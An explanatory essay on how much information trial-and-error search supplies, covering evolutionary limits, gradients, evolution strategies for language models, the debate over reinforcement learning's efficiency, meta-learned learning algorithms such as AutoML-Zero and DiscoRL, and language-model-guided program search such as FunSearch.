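Here *N* is the population size, *C* is the variation in fitness, measured in bits, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If half the candidates reproduce equally and the other half not at all, *C* is one bit. A sexual population of 1,000 therefore can't gain more than 2,000 bits in a generation, and MacKay's population gains far less.

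Earlier theorists, including Motoo Kimura, had derived much stricter limits, which Hledík and colleagues attribute to models that leave out chance. If selection is so strong that a good gene is certain to take over at once, every choice of a parent provides the same information, and the population gains only one bit per unit of *C*. Under weak selection, it can gain up to *N* bits per unit. In one of their simulations, weak selection maintained 88 bits in a population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 sites in its genome. Selection favoured the good version at each site only slightly, so a typical site held less than a tenth of a bit.

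In an artificial search, *N* is also the number of candidates the computer has to test. Doubling the population doubles both the ceiling and the number of tests, so a larger population saves rounds but doesn't make each trial more informative. MacKay, like Wilf and Ewens, assumed that a good gene helps regardless of what the other genes are. If that isn't true, shuffling the genes also breaks up good combinations, and a gain of √*G* isn't guaranteed.

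### A correction for every parameter

Most modern machine learning uses gradients instead of selecting among candidates. A model's *parameters* are its adjustable numbers, and its *gradient* gives the direction and rate at which the error would change as each parameter increases. With the gradient, a learner can improve every parameter at once.

Suppose the baker's apprentice builds a model that predicts the height of a loaf from the quantities of three ingredients. The model multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results. The quantities are 1, 2 and 3, and all the weights start at 1, so the prediction is 6. The loaf's actual height is 10, so the squared error is 16.

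Calculus gives the gradient for each weight as twice the miss times the quantity of that ingredient: −8, −16 and −24. All three weights should rise, the third most. If the apprentice subtracts a hundredth of each gradient from its weight, the weights become 1.08, 1.16 and 1.24. The prediction rises to 7.12 and the error falls to 8.3, about half its previous value, after a single loaf.

*Backpropagation* does the same for a network with many layers. The computer runs the model once and keeps the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the error, calculating how much each operation contributed to it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so the whole correction takes about as much as three forward runs, however many parameters the model has.

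Without calculus, the apprentice can change one weight slightly, see whether the error falls, and go on to the next. That takes four runs, one for the starting error and one for each of the three weights. In 1961 Minsky wrote that the "great virtue" of this kind of hill-climbing is that the effort of finding the direction grows only linearly with the number of parameters, whereas the effort of the searches he compared it with grows exponentially. But a model with a billion parameters would still need a billion runs for each small step.

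Minsky also described a faster variant, in which all the parameters jitter randomly at once and the machine correlates each jitter with the change in the score. The apprentice might raise the first and third weights by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.01. The prediction improves to 6.02, so he wrongly concludes that he should keep lowering the second weight. If he raises the first two and lowers the third, the prediction stays at 6 and he learns nothing. Such mistakes cancel out over many trials, but with *n* parameters that all matter equally, a random direction captures on average only 1/*n* of the squared length of the gradient. So it takes on the order of *n* trials to match one step of backpropagation.

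All three corrections came from a single number, the miss of 4, combined with quantities the apprentice already knew, so backpropagation doesn't get more information from the loaf. It provides credit assignment, but only through calculations it can differentiate. It can't work backwards through a customer's decision to buy the loaf, or through the test that passed or failed one of Campaigne's programs.

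### Tuning billions of parameters with thirty trials

If the number of trials really had to grow with the number of parameters, random perturbation would be useless for large language models. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab tried it anyway, using an *evolution strategy*:

1. Make thirty copies of the model and add a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task.
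3. Average the thirty sets of random changes, giving more weight to those that scored well, and move the model a small step in that direction.

The models had between half a billion and eight billion parameters. One task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. The evolution strategy did better on this task than standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts.

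Thirty trials provide very little information. Ranking thirty copies from best to worst conveys at most about 108 bits, which is much more than the roughly 5 bits from picking only the best, but tiny compared with billions of parameters.

The proposed explanation is that only a few directions matter. The apprentice's prediction depends on just one combination of his three weights. Suppose he adds weights for a thousand more ingredients, none of which is in this loaf. Testing the weights one by one would now take 1,004 runs, but random jitter would work as well as before because the extra weights don't affect the score. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tuned models with up to 66 billion parameters using two runs per step. They proved that, under certain conditions, the slowdown depends on the effective number of directions in which the error surface curves, and this number can be far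 smaller than the number of parameters. Qiyao Liang and colleagues made a similar argument in 2026 for the populations of about thirty.

The number of trials needed grows with the number of parameters that matter independently, not necessarily with the total, and nobody can work out that number from the model's size. It seems to be small when a model already has most of the skill it needs. In 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch using an evolution strategy with populations in the hundreds of thousands. They didn't show that smaller populations would fail, but the contrast with models that already have most of the skill is what one would expect if an untrained model has many more parameters that matter independently.

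Drift in directions that don't affect the score can still do damage. The apprentice's thousand extra weights have been drifting at random, so his predictions will be worse when he bakes with the ingredients those weights apply to. Immanuel Abdi and colleagues reported something similar in 2026. Their evolution strategy performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning, but it changed the model's parameters far more and made the model forget more of its earlier abilities.

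These experiments also compare random perturbation with backpropagation in a setting where backpropagation has less of an advantage. In reinforcement learning, backpropagation can calculate how to make every token in an answer more likely, but not which tokens should become more likely. If the reward is one number for the whole answer, both methods can only estimate this, and the evolution strategy loses much less by ignoring the gradient than it would if the training data gave the correct token at every step.

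### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Whether one number per answer is enough became a practical question when AI companies began putting large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning (RL). In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL provides far less information than *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Pre-training supplies at most 16 bits per token, and Ord estimated about 3 for most of a training run, once the model can predict much of the text. In RL, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before finding out whether it was right gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimated that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training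 than pre-training.

He checked the figure for pre-training against GPT-4, which he assumed had about 10^12 parameters and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. Its parameters take up about 3 × 10^13 bits, or 3 bits per token. This is a weak check because it measures the model's capacity rather than how much the model has stored. Even if the true figure were ten times lower, though, the gap would remain enormous.

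The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added in 2025 that low success rates, as well as long answers, limit how much a model learns from each trial. A pass-or-fail result provides close to one bit of information only when the model succeeds about half the time, and a beginner succeeds far less often. If each tenfold improvement, starting with the one from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000, takes about the same amount of computation, the model spends most of its training on trials that almost all fail and provide almost no information. Patel concluded that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds fairly often.

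Yet reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pre-training can't do, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that calls itself speculative. The essay's explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training have little to do with any particular task. A model trained on a solved equation learns how to solve it, but also whether the writer preferred "hence" to "therefore". A pass or a fail measures only success, so the few bits it carries all push the model in the direction the trainer wants.

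Ord had already conceded much of this, noting that the number of bits a model receives is only an upper limit on what it learns, and that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. Similarly, a record of coin tosses supplies one new bit with every toss, but no learner gets better at anything by studying it.

The essay's main evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers, with a correction for every token, works less well than reinforcement learning. If dense feedback were always better, imitation should work much better. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those answers itself, so their wording contains no new information about the world. The only new information is which answers passed, and reinforcement learning uses that too, along with the answers that failed. The experiment therefore compares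 two ways of using the same few bits.

A pass or a fail can also be a very noisy signal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says so in a footnote, but it goes too far in calling the result "all signal". The essay mentions answers that fail because the model forgot to put its result in the required box. Such a failure penalizes good reasoning for a formatting mistake, and only many more trials can separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the formatting.

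There is good evidence for the essay's view that the right few bits can be enough for a large gain. In 2026 John Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring a model of nearly eight billion parameters to 91 per cent on school mathematics problems while training only 13 numbers, which total 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Supervised training on written solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

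A fast gain from reinforcement learning does not prove that the rewards taught the model anything. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve other families of models. In Qwen's case, the training had apparently strengthened existing habits that happened to help.

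Both experiments started from a model that was already close to the goal. The two sides largely agree about learning from nothing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that reinforcement learning can't teach a language from nothing, because that takes too many bits. It gives a similar reason why older game-playing programs needed millions of hours of play to learn games that a person picks up in minutes. They had to learn to see and act as well as to win, all from the score. For a machine that starts without knowledge, the shortage of information is therefore as serious as Ord and Patel say.

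How far the method can take a model that starts with a great deal is still in dispute. In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord guessed that because of the missing bits, models would become very good at the tasks they trained on without improving much elsewhere. The reply agrees that the gains are uneven but attributes this to the choice of tasks, since nobody rewards the model for anything else. Uneven gains fit both accounts, so observing them doesn't help decide between the two. It would help to know whether training on a much wider range of tasks produces broad improvement at a reasonable cost.

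In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also used OpenAI's published results to estimate that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model compute 100 times longer on its answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

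Even if the estimate is right, low information per trial doesn't fully explain why returns shrink faster than in pre-training. If every trial were a thousand times less informative than in pre-training, each gain would take a thousand times more computation, but the tenth doubling of computation would still help as much relative to the ninth. For returns to shrink faster, trials have to become less informative as training goes on. That may well happen, because harder tasks take longer answers, and each answer is still judged only once.

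### Feedback with more in it

If the shortage of information is a real obstacle, richer feedback should let a model learn from fewer trials. One way to provide it is to reward separate steps. Another is *distillation*, in which a stronger model acts as the teacher. The student writes an answer, and at every token the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each possible next token. The student gets thousands of corrections per answer instead of one.

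In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a model with eight billion parameters. Distillation gave better results in mathematics and programming and used about a tenth of the computing time. That figure excludes the computing time needed to train the teacher model.

The same year, Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran an experiment that separates finding a skill from learning it. They improved a model by reinforcement learning, then used the improved version to teach a copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in seven to ten times fewer training steps. Since everything the copy learned from the teacher came from the earlier reinforcement learning, the difference shows how much of that training had gone into discovering what to do. Training with a teacher avoids repeating this search, but producing the first teacher still requires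 it.

Written feedback can help without a stronger teacher. When a program fails a test, the computer usually reports which line failed and the expected value, but ordinary reinforcement learning discards this information. In 2025, Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues built a system that uses it. A language model reads the record of several attempts, including the error messages, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions for the next attempts. The system keeps the instructions that score best. It beat reinforcement learning by up to 20 per cent and used up to 35 times fewer trials, though it changed only the instructions, not the model's parameters.

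In 2026 Jonas Hübotter and colleagues used written feedback to change the parameters too. Their model attempts a problem, reads the resulting error message, and then re-estimates how likely each token of its attempt is, given that message. It trains itself towards the revised probabilities, so one error message provides a correction for every token. On hard problems graded only as pass or fail, the method found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. It is close to what Turing wanted from his "unemotional" channels, and it also requires a pupil that can already read.

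## Searching for a learner instead of a finished program

A machine that starts from nothing has no way to learn from error messages, so they are useless to it. An outer loop of trial and error can search for a way to learn from them. This search is slow, but nobody has to repeat it for each new task.

A learner can be reused on many tasks, which saves repeating the search for each one. Less obviously, learning can make the outer search easier even when there is only one task.

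### Twenty switches

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan simulated organisms whose brains had 20 possible connections. An organism benefited only if all 20 were set correctly, which was one of about a million (2^20) possible settings. A brain with 19 correct connections did no better than a brain with none, so selection could not favor brains that were closer to the correct setting.

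Each connection had its own gene, which came in three versions. A 1 made the connection, a 0 left it out, and a ? installed a switch for the organism to set during its life. The good network had every connection present, so a 1 was always correct and a 0 always wrong. The organism learned only by trying random settings of its switches, and it stopped if it hit on the good network.

Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and gives its details. There were 1,000 organisms, and each could make 1,000 guesses. At the start, half the genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0. There was no mutation, so new combinations came only from mating. An organism's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

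1 + 19 × (guesses left over) / 1,000.

An organism that never found the good network therefore scored 1, and one born with it scored 20. A single 0 ruled out success, however long the organism guessed. An organism with no 0s and *k* switches needed 2^*k* guesses on average, which gives these scores:

| Switches left to guessing, all other genes correct | Average guesses needed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
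| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | none | 20 |

With guessing, fitness rises gradually as more of an organism's genes are correct, instead of jumping only when all of them are. Every ? that becomes a 1 halves the number of guesses needed, so the organism succeeds sooner and leaves more offspring. The offspring inherit only their parents' genes, not the settings their parents found by guessing, but the parents who learned fastest tended to have more of the correct genes. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

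*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0s disappear from the population within about 20 generations, leaving about 55 per cent 1s and 45 per cent ?s. That takes 20,000 organisms, a fiftieth of the million that an unguided search would need on average. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated evolution never solved the problem without learning.

Learning reduces the number of organisms needed for the first discovery, but not the number of guesses. The first generation alone can make a million guesses, and in a random population each has the same chance of success as a blind guess, about one in a million. For the same reason, Belew's estimate that about two of the first 1,000 organisms succeed is too high; the true figure is below one. Learning helps after the first discovery, when organisms mate. An organism born with the good network would fail to pass it on when mating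 with almost any other, because the offspring would get a mixture of right and wrong genes. Learning lets offspring that inherit only some of the right genes find the rest.

Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism, while taking much less time and energy. The simulation supports this, but the saving comes from using less time and energy per trial. If setting the switches took as long as growing an animal, the organisms would have first found the network no sooner than a blind guesser.

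Hinton and Nowlan explained why so many ?s remained by pointing out that an organism can set a few switches in a few guesses, so selection hardly favours fixing the last ones in the genes. The table supports this for the last five. But the 45 per cent that remained is nine of the 20 genes, and an organism with nine switches left to learn scores only about 12 out of 20, so it still has a lot to gain. The absence of mutation is probably more important, because once every surviving organism has a ? in the same place, mating can't bring back a 1.

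The example is deliberately extreme, and it assumes that an organism can recognise the good network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan thought the effect would be of little interest where evolution already had a smooth slope to climb. Cooperation can also create such a slope. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by letting a group of four organisms succeed if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes rose rapidly to 16 and then slowly towards 20.

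### A genome too small for a wiring list

The genes in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation could in principle have set every connection, but human genes can't do this for a human brain. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* notes that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells). Even at one bit per synapse, specifying them all would take about 17,000 times as many bits as the genome's six billion.

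The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. He argued that since the genome can't list the connections, it must contain compact rules for growing a brain, and that the structure these rules produce lets an animal learn very quickly. A nematode doesn't have this problem because its 302 neurons allow only about 91,000 one-way connections, which its genome of roughly 200 million bits could list many times over.

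The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a synapse need not hold any independent information. Byrnes corrected his post to say that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. A short rule could also produce complicated wiring without any learning. So the genome's size shows that it must contain rules instead of a list, but not how much of the brain's final state is learned. Zador thought that most animal behaviour is innate, while Byrnes thinks that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. These views are less opposed than they sound, since a spider can be born able to build a web without knowing anything in Byrnes's sense.

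Natural selection had to find at most six billion bits, the most the genome can hold, which is fewer than a finished adult brain would take to specify. Each bit that a blind search doesn't have to specify halves the expected number of tries. The limit also favours learning, because the genome has no room for everything a person comes to know. If it could store that knowledge directly, there would be less need for the search to find a learner.

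### Evolving a learning algorithm from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tested whether a computer could find a complete learning algorithm by mutation and selection. Each candidate was a program in three parts, and the computer tested it like this:

1. *Setup* runs once and can put starting values into a small memory.
2. For each training example, *Predict* sees the input and writes down an answer. *Learn* then sees the correct answer and can change the memory.
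3. *Predict* answers a set of new examples without any help from *Learn*, and its errors determine the score.

These three steps make up the inner loop. The outer loop keeps a population of programs. It usually picks ten at random, copies the best, changes the copy and removes the oldest program. A change can add or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole part at random, or alter a detail such as which memory location an instruction reads. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that students learn by the end of high school. The researchers left out derivatives on purpose, so any gradient calculation had to emerge from the search.

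They first measured the density of solutions by generating programs at random. The easiest task was linear regression, in which the correct answer is a weighted sum of eight input numbers. Only one program in ten million learned this better than a hand-written one. For the hardest of the simple tasks, the density was about one in 10^12. Even these figures come from a simplified search, which allowed only the operations a known solution needed and fixed the length of each part to match that solution.

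On the easiest task, evolution was five times as efficient as random search, but it still succeeded only once for every two million programs. Each evolutionary run tested 10,000 programs, so about one run in 200 succeeded. The researchers counted at most one success per run, which slightly understates evolution's advantage. That advantage grew as solutions became rarer. When the data came from a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, evolution still succeeded, but random search found no solutions.

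The experiment with data from neural networks also shows what makes a search find a learner. When the researchers scored programs on a single task, evolution found one with the right formula and weights already written in, so it had nothing left to learn. When they scored programs on 100 tasks, each with different weights, stored answers no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that started with random weights and corrected them by backpropagation. A search therefore needs selection pressure that favors learning over memorizing, which a varied set of tasks or a small genome can provide.

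#### Making trials cheap

The search went through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, partly because the researchers used proxy tasks, which were smaller versions of the real one. The real task was to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs. The proxy tasks compressed each photograph from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256.

Two further methods avoided wasted work. Many mutations, such as those that make a program write to a memory location that nothing reads, don't change what the program does. The computer ran each new program on ten training examples and ten test examples, turned its 20 answers into a fingerprint, and reused the old score if that fingerprint matched one from an earlier program. This made the search four times faster. The computer also stopped training any program that fell short of a threshold set by the rest of the population, which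 made the search another five times faster.

The researchers measured what these improvements were worth by adding them one at a time. They repeated each version of a simplified search 30 times, using 1,000 processes for five days, and counted how often it found something better than an ordinary small neural network:

| Version of the search | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 0% |
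| Programs can move between populations | 0% |
| Also reuses scores of duplicates | 13% |
| Also uses a second set of images for half the populations | 27% |
| Also stops poor programs early | 53% |

With 100 processes, the best version succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, and with ten processes it never succeeded. The compute needed per trial and the amount of hardware therefore determined whether the search found anything within five days, not just how fast it ran.

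#### What the search found

The main experiment started with empty programs and ran 10,000 processes for five days. If every core had kept up the stated speed, one run would have tried between 9 and 43 trillion programs. That is similar to the number of multicellular animals in human ancestry, which is about twenty trillion by Winfield's figures, though each trial here took a fraction of a millisecond.

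In 13 of 20 runs, the search found a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new proxy tasks. The best program then got 84.1 per cent of the full-sized photographs right, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network and 77.7 per cent for a simpler standard method. It also did better on three other collections of images. The program used several methods researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from many stages of training.

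Real and colleagues also started some searches from a working neural network and varied the conditions. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known way of coping with little data, but none of 30 did so with 800 examples. When training had to be short, all 30 runs made the corrections smaller as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 when there was plenty of time. Luck is an unlikely explanation for these results, because the search kept finding the same remedy for the same difficulty.

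A gain of two percentage points over a very simple network is modest, though, and the programs could not express some of the most important methods in modern image recognition. They had no loops, so each layer of a network had to evolve separately.

People also supplied a good deal of what the name "Zero" might seem to rule out:

- the division into Setup, Predict and Learn, and the loop that runs them in the right order;
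- the correct answer for every training example, which is much richer feedback than a pass or a fail;
- operations on whole vectors and matrices, which suit neural networks well;
- for the rediscovery of backpropagation, a list restricted to the operations that a two-layer network needs, and a fixed length for each part;
- the proxy tasks, and the work of adjusting the winning programs for full-sized images.

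The last item took more than routine tuning, because some programs calculated the size of their corrections from a quantity that happened to have a good value on the proxies but not on larger images. The researchers had to read the code to find the lines that did this, then replace them by hand.

*AutoML-Zero* started without a learning algorithm, though not from nothing. It is good evidence that mutation and selection can find a learning algorithm when each trial takes very little compute and people have set up the training tasks.

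### From evolved formulas to learned rules

Most later searches kept a human-designed learner and looked for only one important part of it. In 2021 John Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved formulas for reinforcement learning that measure how wrong an agent's estimates are. One search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects an estimate of future reward by comparing it with a later estimate. Samuel's checkers program had used the same idea decades earlier.

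In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used evolution to find Lion, an *optimizer*, which is a rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. Lion mixes the latest gradient with a running average of earlier ones. It then moves every parameter by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the mixture. Lion uses less memory than Adam, the usual optimizer, which also tracks how large each parameter's gradients have been. But the team started the search with a version of Adam, so they were improving an already excellent rule.

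Another line of work replaces the formula with a neural network and trains that network in the outer loop. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained such a network to determine both what an agent predicts and how it learns from its predictions. Researchers had normally decided in advance that an agent should predict its future reward, but here training produced an alternative. Oh and colleagues trained the network only on toy problems, yet agents that used it could play Atari video games at what the paper called a "non-trivial" level.

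Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results from a larger search. Its method, DiscoRL, gives the same learning rule to many agents, which use it while they play. The rule is a neural network that takes what has happened to an agent as input and produces targets for the agent's choices and predictions. The outer loop calculates how a change in the rule would have affected the agents' later success and adjusts the rule accordingly.

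The search produced one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary. (On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This figure is the average of the middle half of the results.) Because the search had used the same games, the score alone would be weak evidence that the rule is a good general learner. But the rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of game environments not used in the search. Another version, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and did better, which fits the contrast between one task and a hundred in *AutoML-Zero*.

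*GREMLIN* (2026), which describes a smaller search of the same kind, reports that discovering Disco57 took about 600 million steps of play per game, or 34.2 billion in all. Each agent had a lifetime of 20 to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it, so the search used only about 3 to 30 lifetimes per game. That would hardly have been enough to train a neural network if each lifetime had produced only a final score. DiscoRL needed so few because it uses gradients in the outer loop too, and can correct the rule many times within one agent's lifetime.

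*GREMLIN* used 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer, including 43 million for testing the agents' performance. But its agents received a short list of numbers instead of screen images, so the two searches' problems weren't equally hard. Its lifetimes were also 200 times shorter, mainly to save money, and the researchers did not establish that the rule had stopped improving.

These rules may also fail in conditions absent from their training environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes one such condition. When two agents cooperate and both are learning, every change in one alters what the other has to learn. A rule developed with single agents has never been exposed to this condition, so its success on new single-player games is little evidence of how well it would work here.

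Researchers have several other ways to run the outer loop. One is to ask language models to propose changes, an approach that *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares with others.

### When the search pays for itself

Suppose that a search tries *K* learners and that testing each one costs *c*. If the best learner saves an amount *s* on every later task, and there are *M* later tasks, the search pays when

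*K* × *c* < *s* × *M*.

The main *AutoML-Zero* experiment shows how much depends on *s*. It used 10,000 cores for five days, or 1.2 million core-hours, which is the left side of the inequality for one run.

Without a learner, someone has to search blindly for a finished program for each task. If one program in 10^12 works and a core tests 10,000 a second, each task takes about 28,000 core-hours. A learner that solves each task in about an hour saves nearly all of that time, and by the 44th task it has saved at least as much computing time as the search for it used.

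Someone who already has a good learning algorithm, such as backpropagation, saves much less. Suppose that algorithm needs ten core-hours per task and the newly discovered one needs eight. The search then recovers the compute it used only after 600,000 tasks. Since 7 of the 20 runs failed to beat the hand-designed network, both break-even figures should be about half again as high. *AutoML-Zero* measured improvements in accuracy, not training time, so the savings here are assumptions. Whatever their exact size, the search is much more likely to be worthwhile for someone who has no learning algorithm.

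The time each trial takes matters just as much. At a ten-thousandth of a second per trial, 10^12 trials take about three years on one core. If the inner loop took an hour, they would take more than 100 million years. *s* counts only if the later tasks are similar enough to those in the search for the learner to work on them. If a rule saves time only on Atari games, those savings alone have to make up for the time spent finding it.

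### Do people need the outer loop?

Byrnes argued in 2021 that people would not create human-level AI by a search of this sort, because they can write the learning algorithm themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to source code and learning within a lifetime to running that code. Programmers take the place of evolution in this comparison. Similarly, engineers who wanted to build flapping-wing machines studied how animals fly rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines.

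He also gives a reason why learning algorithms should suit human designers. Automatic search works best for programs that are quick to run and very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs, which needs countless details about how trucks look. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run but rests on a few simple principles, such as that what happened before is likely to happen again.

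Byrnes's strongest argument is based on how long each trial would take. A person needs years to develop common sense, and he expects an early human-level learner to need at least weeks or months. If each trial takes a month and trials must run one after another, ten years allow 120 trials. Each pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, and 120 bits are enough to adjust a few settings in a human-designed algorithm but not to design a new one. Programmers would also look at the results and think of improvements during those years, which would make the search ordinary engineering.

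Several readers objected. One asked why *AutoML-Zero* and the work of Co-Reyes and colleagues didn't already count as inventing learning algorithms automatically. Byrnes replied that anyone using the Co-Reyes formula would first have to write thousands of lines of ordinary code, based on what people know about reinforcement learning. The search supplied one missing formula, which by his calculation contained at most 104 bits. It could find temporal-difference learning because the researchers had made sure their search space included it.

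This answer works well for that experiment but less well for *AutoML-Zero*, which had to find the prediction formula, the gradient and the correction rule together. His post also said that, as far as he knew, no search for a learning algorithm from scratch had produced state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has since weakened that claim. Lehman (2025) noted in a *Nature* commentary on DiscoRL that designing learning algorithms had until then remained mainly a job for human programmers. DiscoRL's rule is a neural network rather than a short formula that people can read. Even so, people designed the agents, the form of the rule and the method for improving it, so Byrnes could still say that they did most of the design.

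Another objection was that an automatic search had already produced a learner of a kind. GPT-3, a language model, could do a new task after reading a few examples, without any change to its parameters. Gradient descent, not a programmer, found the procedure for this while training the model to predict text. Byrnes accepted that such a model learns something from what it reads, but doubted that it could build new ideas on top of one another indefinitely without changing its parameters. A reader replied that an external memory might substitute for changing the parameters, since people also rely on paper.

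They didn't settle this, but the example weakens the argument from slow trials. GPT-3's inner loop took seconds, and its outer loop received a correction for every token of text. The 120-bit limit applies only if the outer loop must wait for a complete lifetime and then learns only how well it went. DiscoRL avoids that limit in a similar way. It is harder to say whether corrections made partway through can shape a learner whose real test comes after months, because a change that helps in the first hour may do harm later.

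Byrnes's last argument was that restricting the search to one kind of neural network could make the learner slower, because the search can only build things out of that network's operations. If the learner needs to sort a list, the search may find a roundabout way to do it by multiplying matrices, which could be many orders of magnitude slower than ordinary sorting code. One reader thought the slowdown would be far less than tenfold, because the designers can choose a network whose operations run efficiently on their hardware and let the search use them. Nobody in the exchange measured the difference.

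Because searches for learners had made so little progress, the same reader was willing to raise an estimate of how many operations an evolution-like search would need from about 10^28 to 10^33. Both numbers are guesses, and even the higher one is 100 million times lower than Cotra's estimate for evolution. Byrnes accepted that AI might be only a few more outer-loop searches away from human-level ability, as long as those searches filled gaps in something people had designed.

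If he is right, a machine can get its learning algorithm without a long search, but like Turing's child machine, it then depends on what its designers already know.

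## Starting from knowledge instead of from nothing

Designers can also use what they know to make each guess in a search more likely to succeed. If a fraction *p* of guesses succeed, the search needs 1/*p* guesses on average. Raising *p* from one in a billion to one in a thousand therefore cuts the average number of guesses by a factor of a million, even though the test and the search space stay the same.

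A language model can give a search for programs knowledge to start from. It assigns a probability to every possible text, and getting a text with probability 2^(−*b*) takes about 2^*b* samples. For a program of forty characters, or 320 bits, the factor in Levin's search was about 2 × 10^96. If a model trained on code can predict that program at half a bit per character, because most of the characters follow from the ones before, the program takes 20 bits, and finding it takes about a million samples.

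The probabilities must add up to one, so a model that gives some programs a higher probability has to give others a lower one. If it gave the same program a probability of 2^(−400), sampling from the model would be far worse than searching blindly. Knowledge helps only when the solution resembles what is already known.

### Plausible changes

In *The Heuristics of Nature* (1980), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat argued that random generate-and-test had failed in automatic programming, and that researchers made progress only when they replaced random changes with plausible ones, chosen by rules of thumb. He also suggested that DNA might contain similar rules about which mutations are worth trying. That claim is much more speculative, but his point about programming doesn't depend on it.

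Lenat's own program AM invented mathematical concepts by modifying the definitions of old ones. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown attributed much of its success to the language Lisp. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a definition often produced another meaningful one. His next program, Eurisko, designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament, but Lenat had sifted through its results himself and gave it only 40 per cent of the credit.

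People had to write the rules of thumb for such programs by hand. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that conventional program evolution has the same difficulty, because choosing useful kinds of mutation takes knowledge of the problem. A language model has already learned common patterns from the code people have written, so nobody needs to list them.

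### A language model as the source of mutations

The present form of the method works like this:

1. A person supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates, and a starting program, which can be trivial.
2. The computer picks some high-scoring programs from a database and shows them to a language model, often with their scores.
3. The model proposes an edit or a new version.
4. The computer runs the result, and the evaluator scores it.
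5. Valid programs go into the database, where the better ones have a higher chance of being picked again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying the variation and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. The model's parameters don't change during the search. The model's knowledge affects only the third step. If the evaluator is sound, a bad suggestion wastes a trial but does not survive.

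#### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues built FunSearch, an early system of this kind, at Google DeepMind. Their main problem was to find large *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each of *n* directions, with no three of the points on a line (lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other). In eight dimensions there are roughly 3^1,600 possibilities.

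The researchers wrote most of the program, which went through the points in order of priority and added each one that didn't break the rule. The language model wrote only the short function that set the priorities, starting from one that treated all points alike. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 experiments found a set that large.

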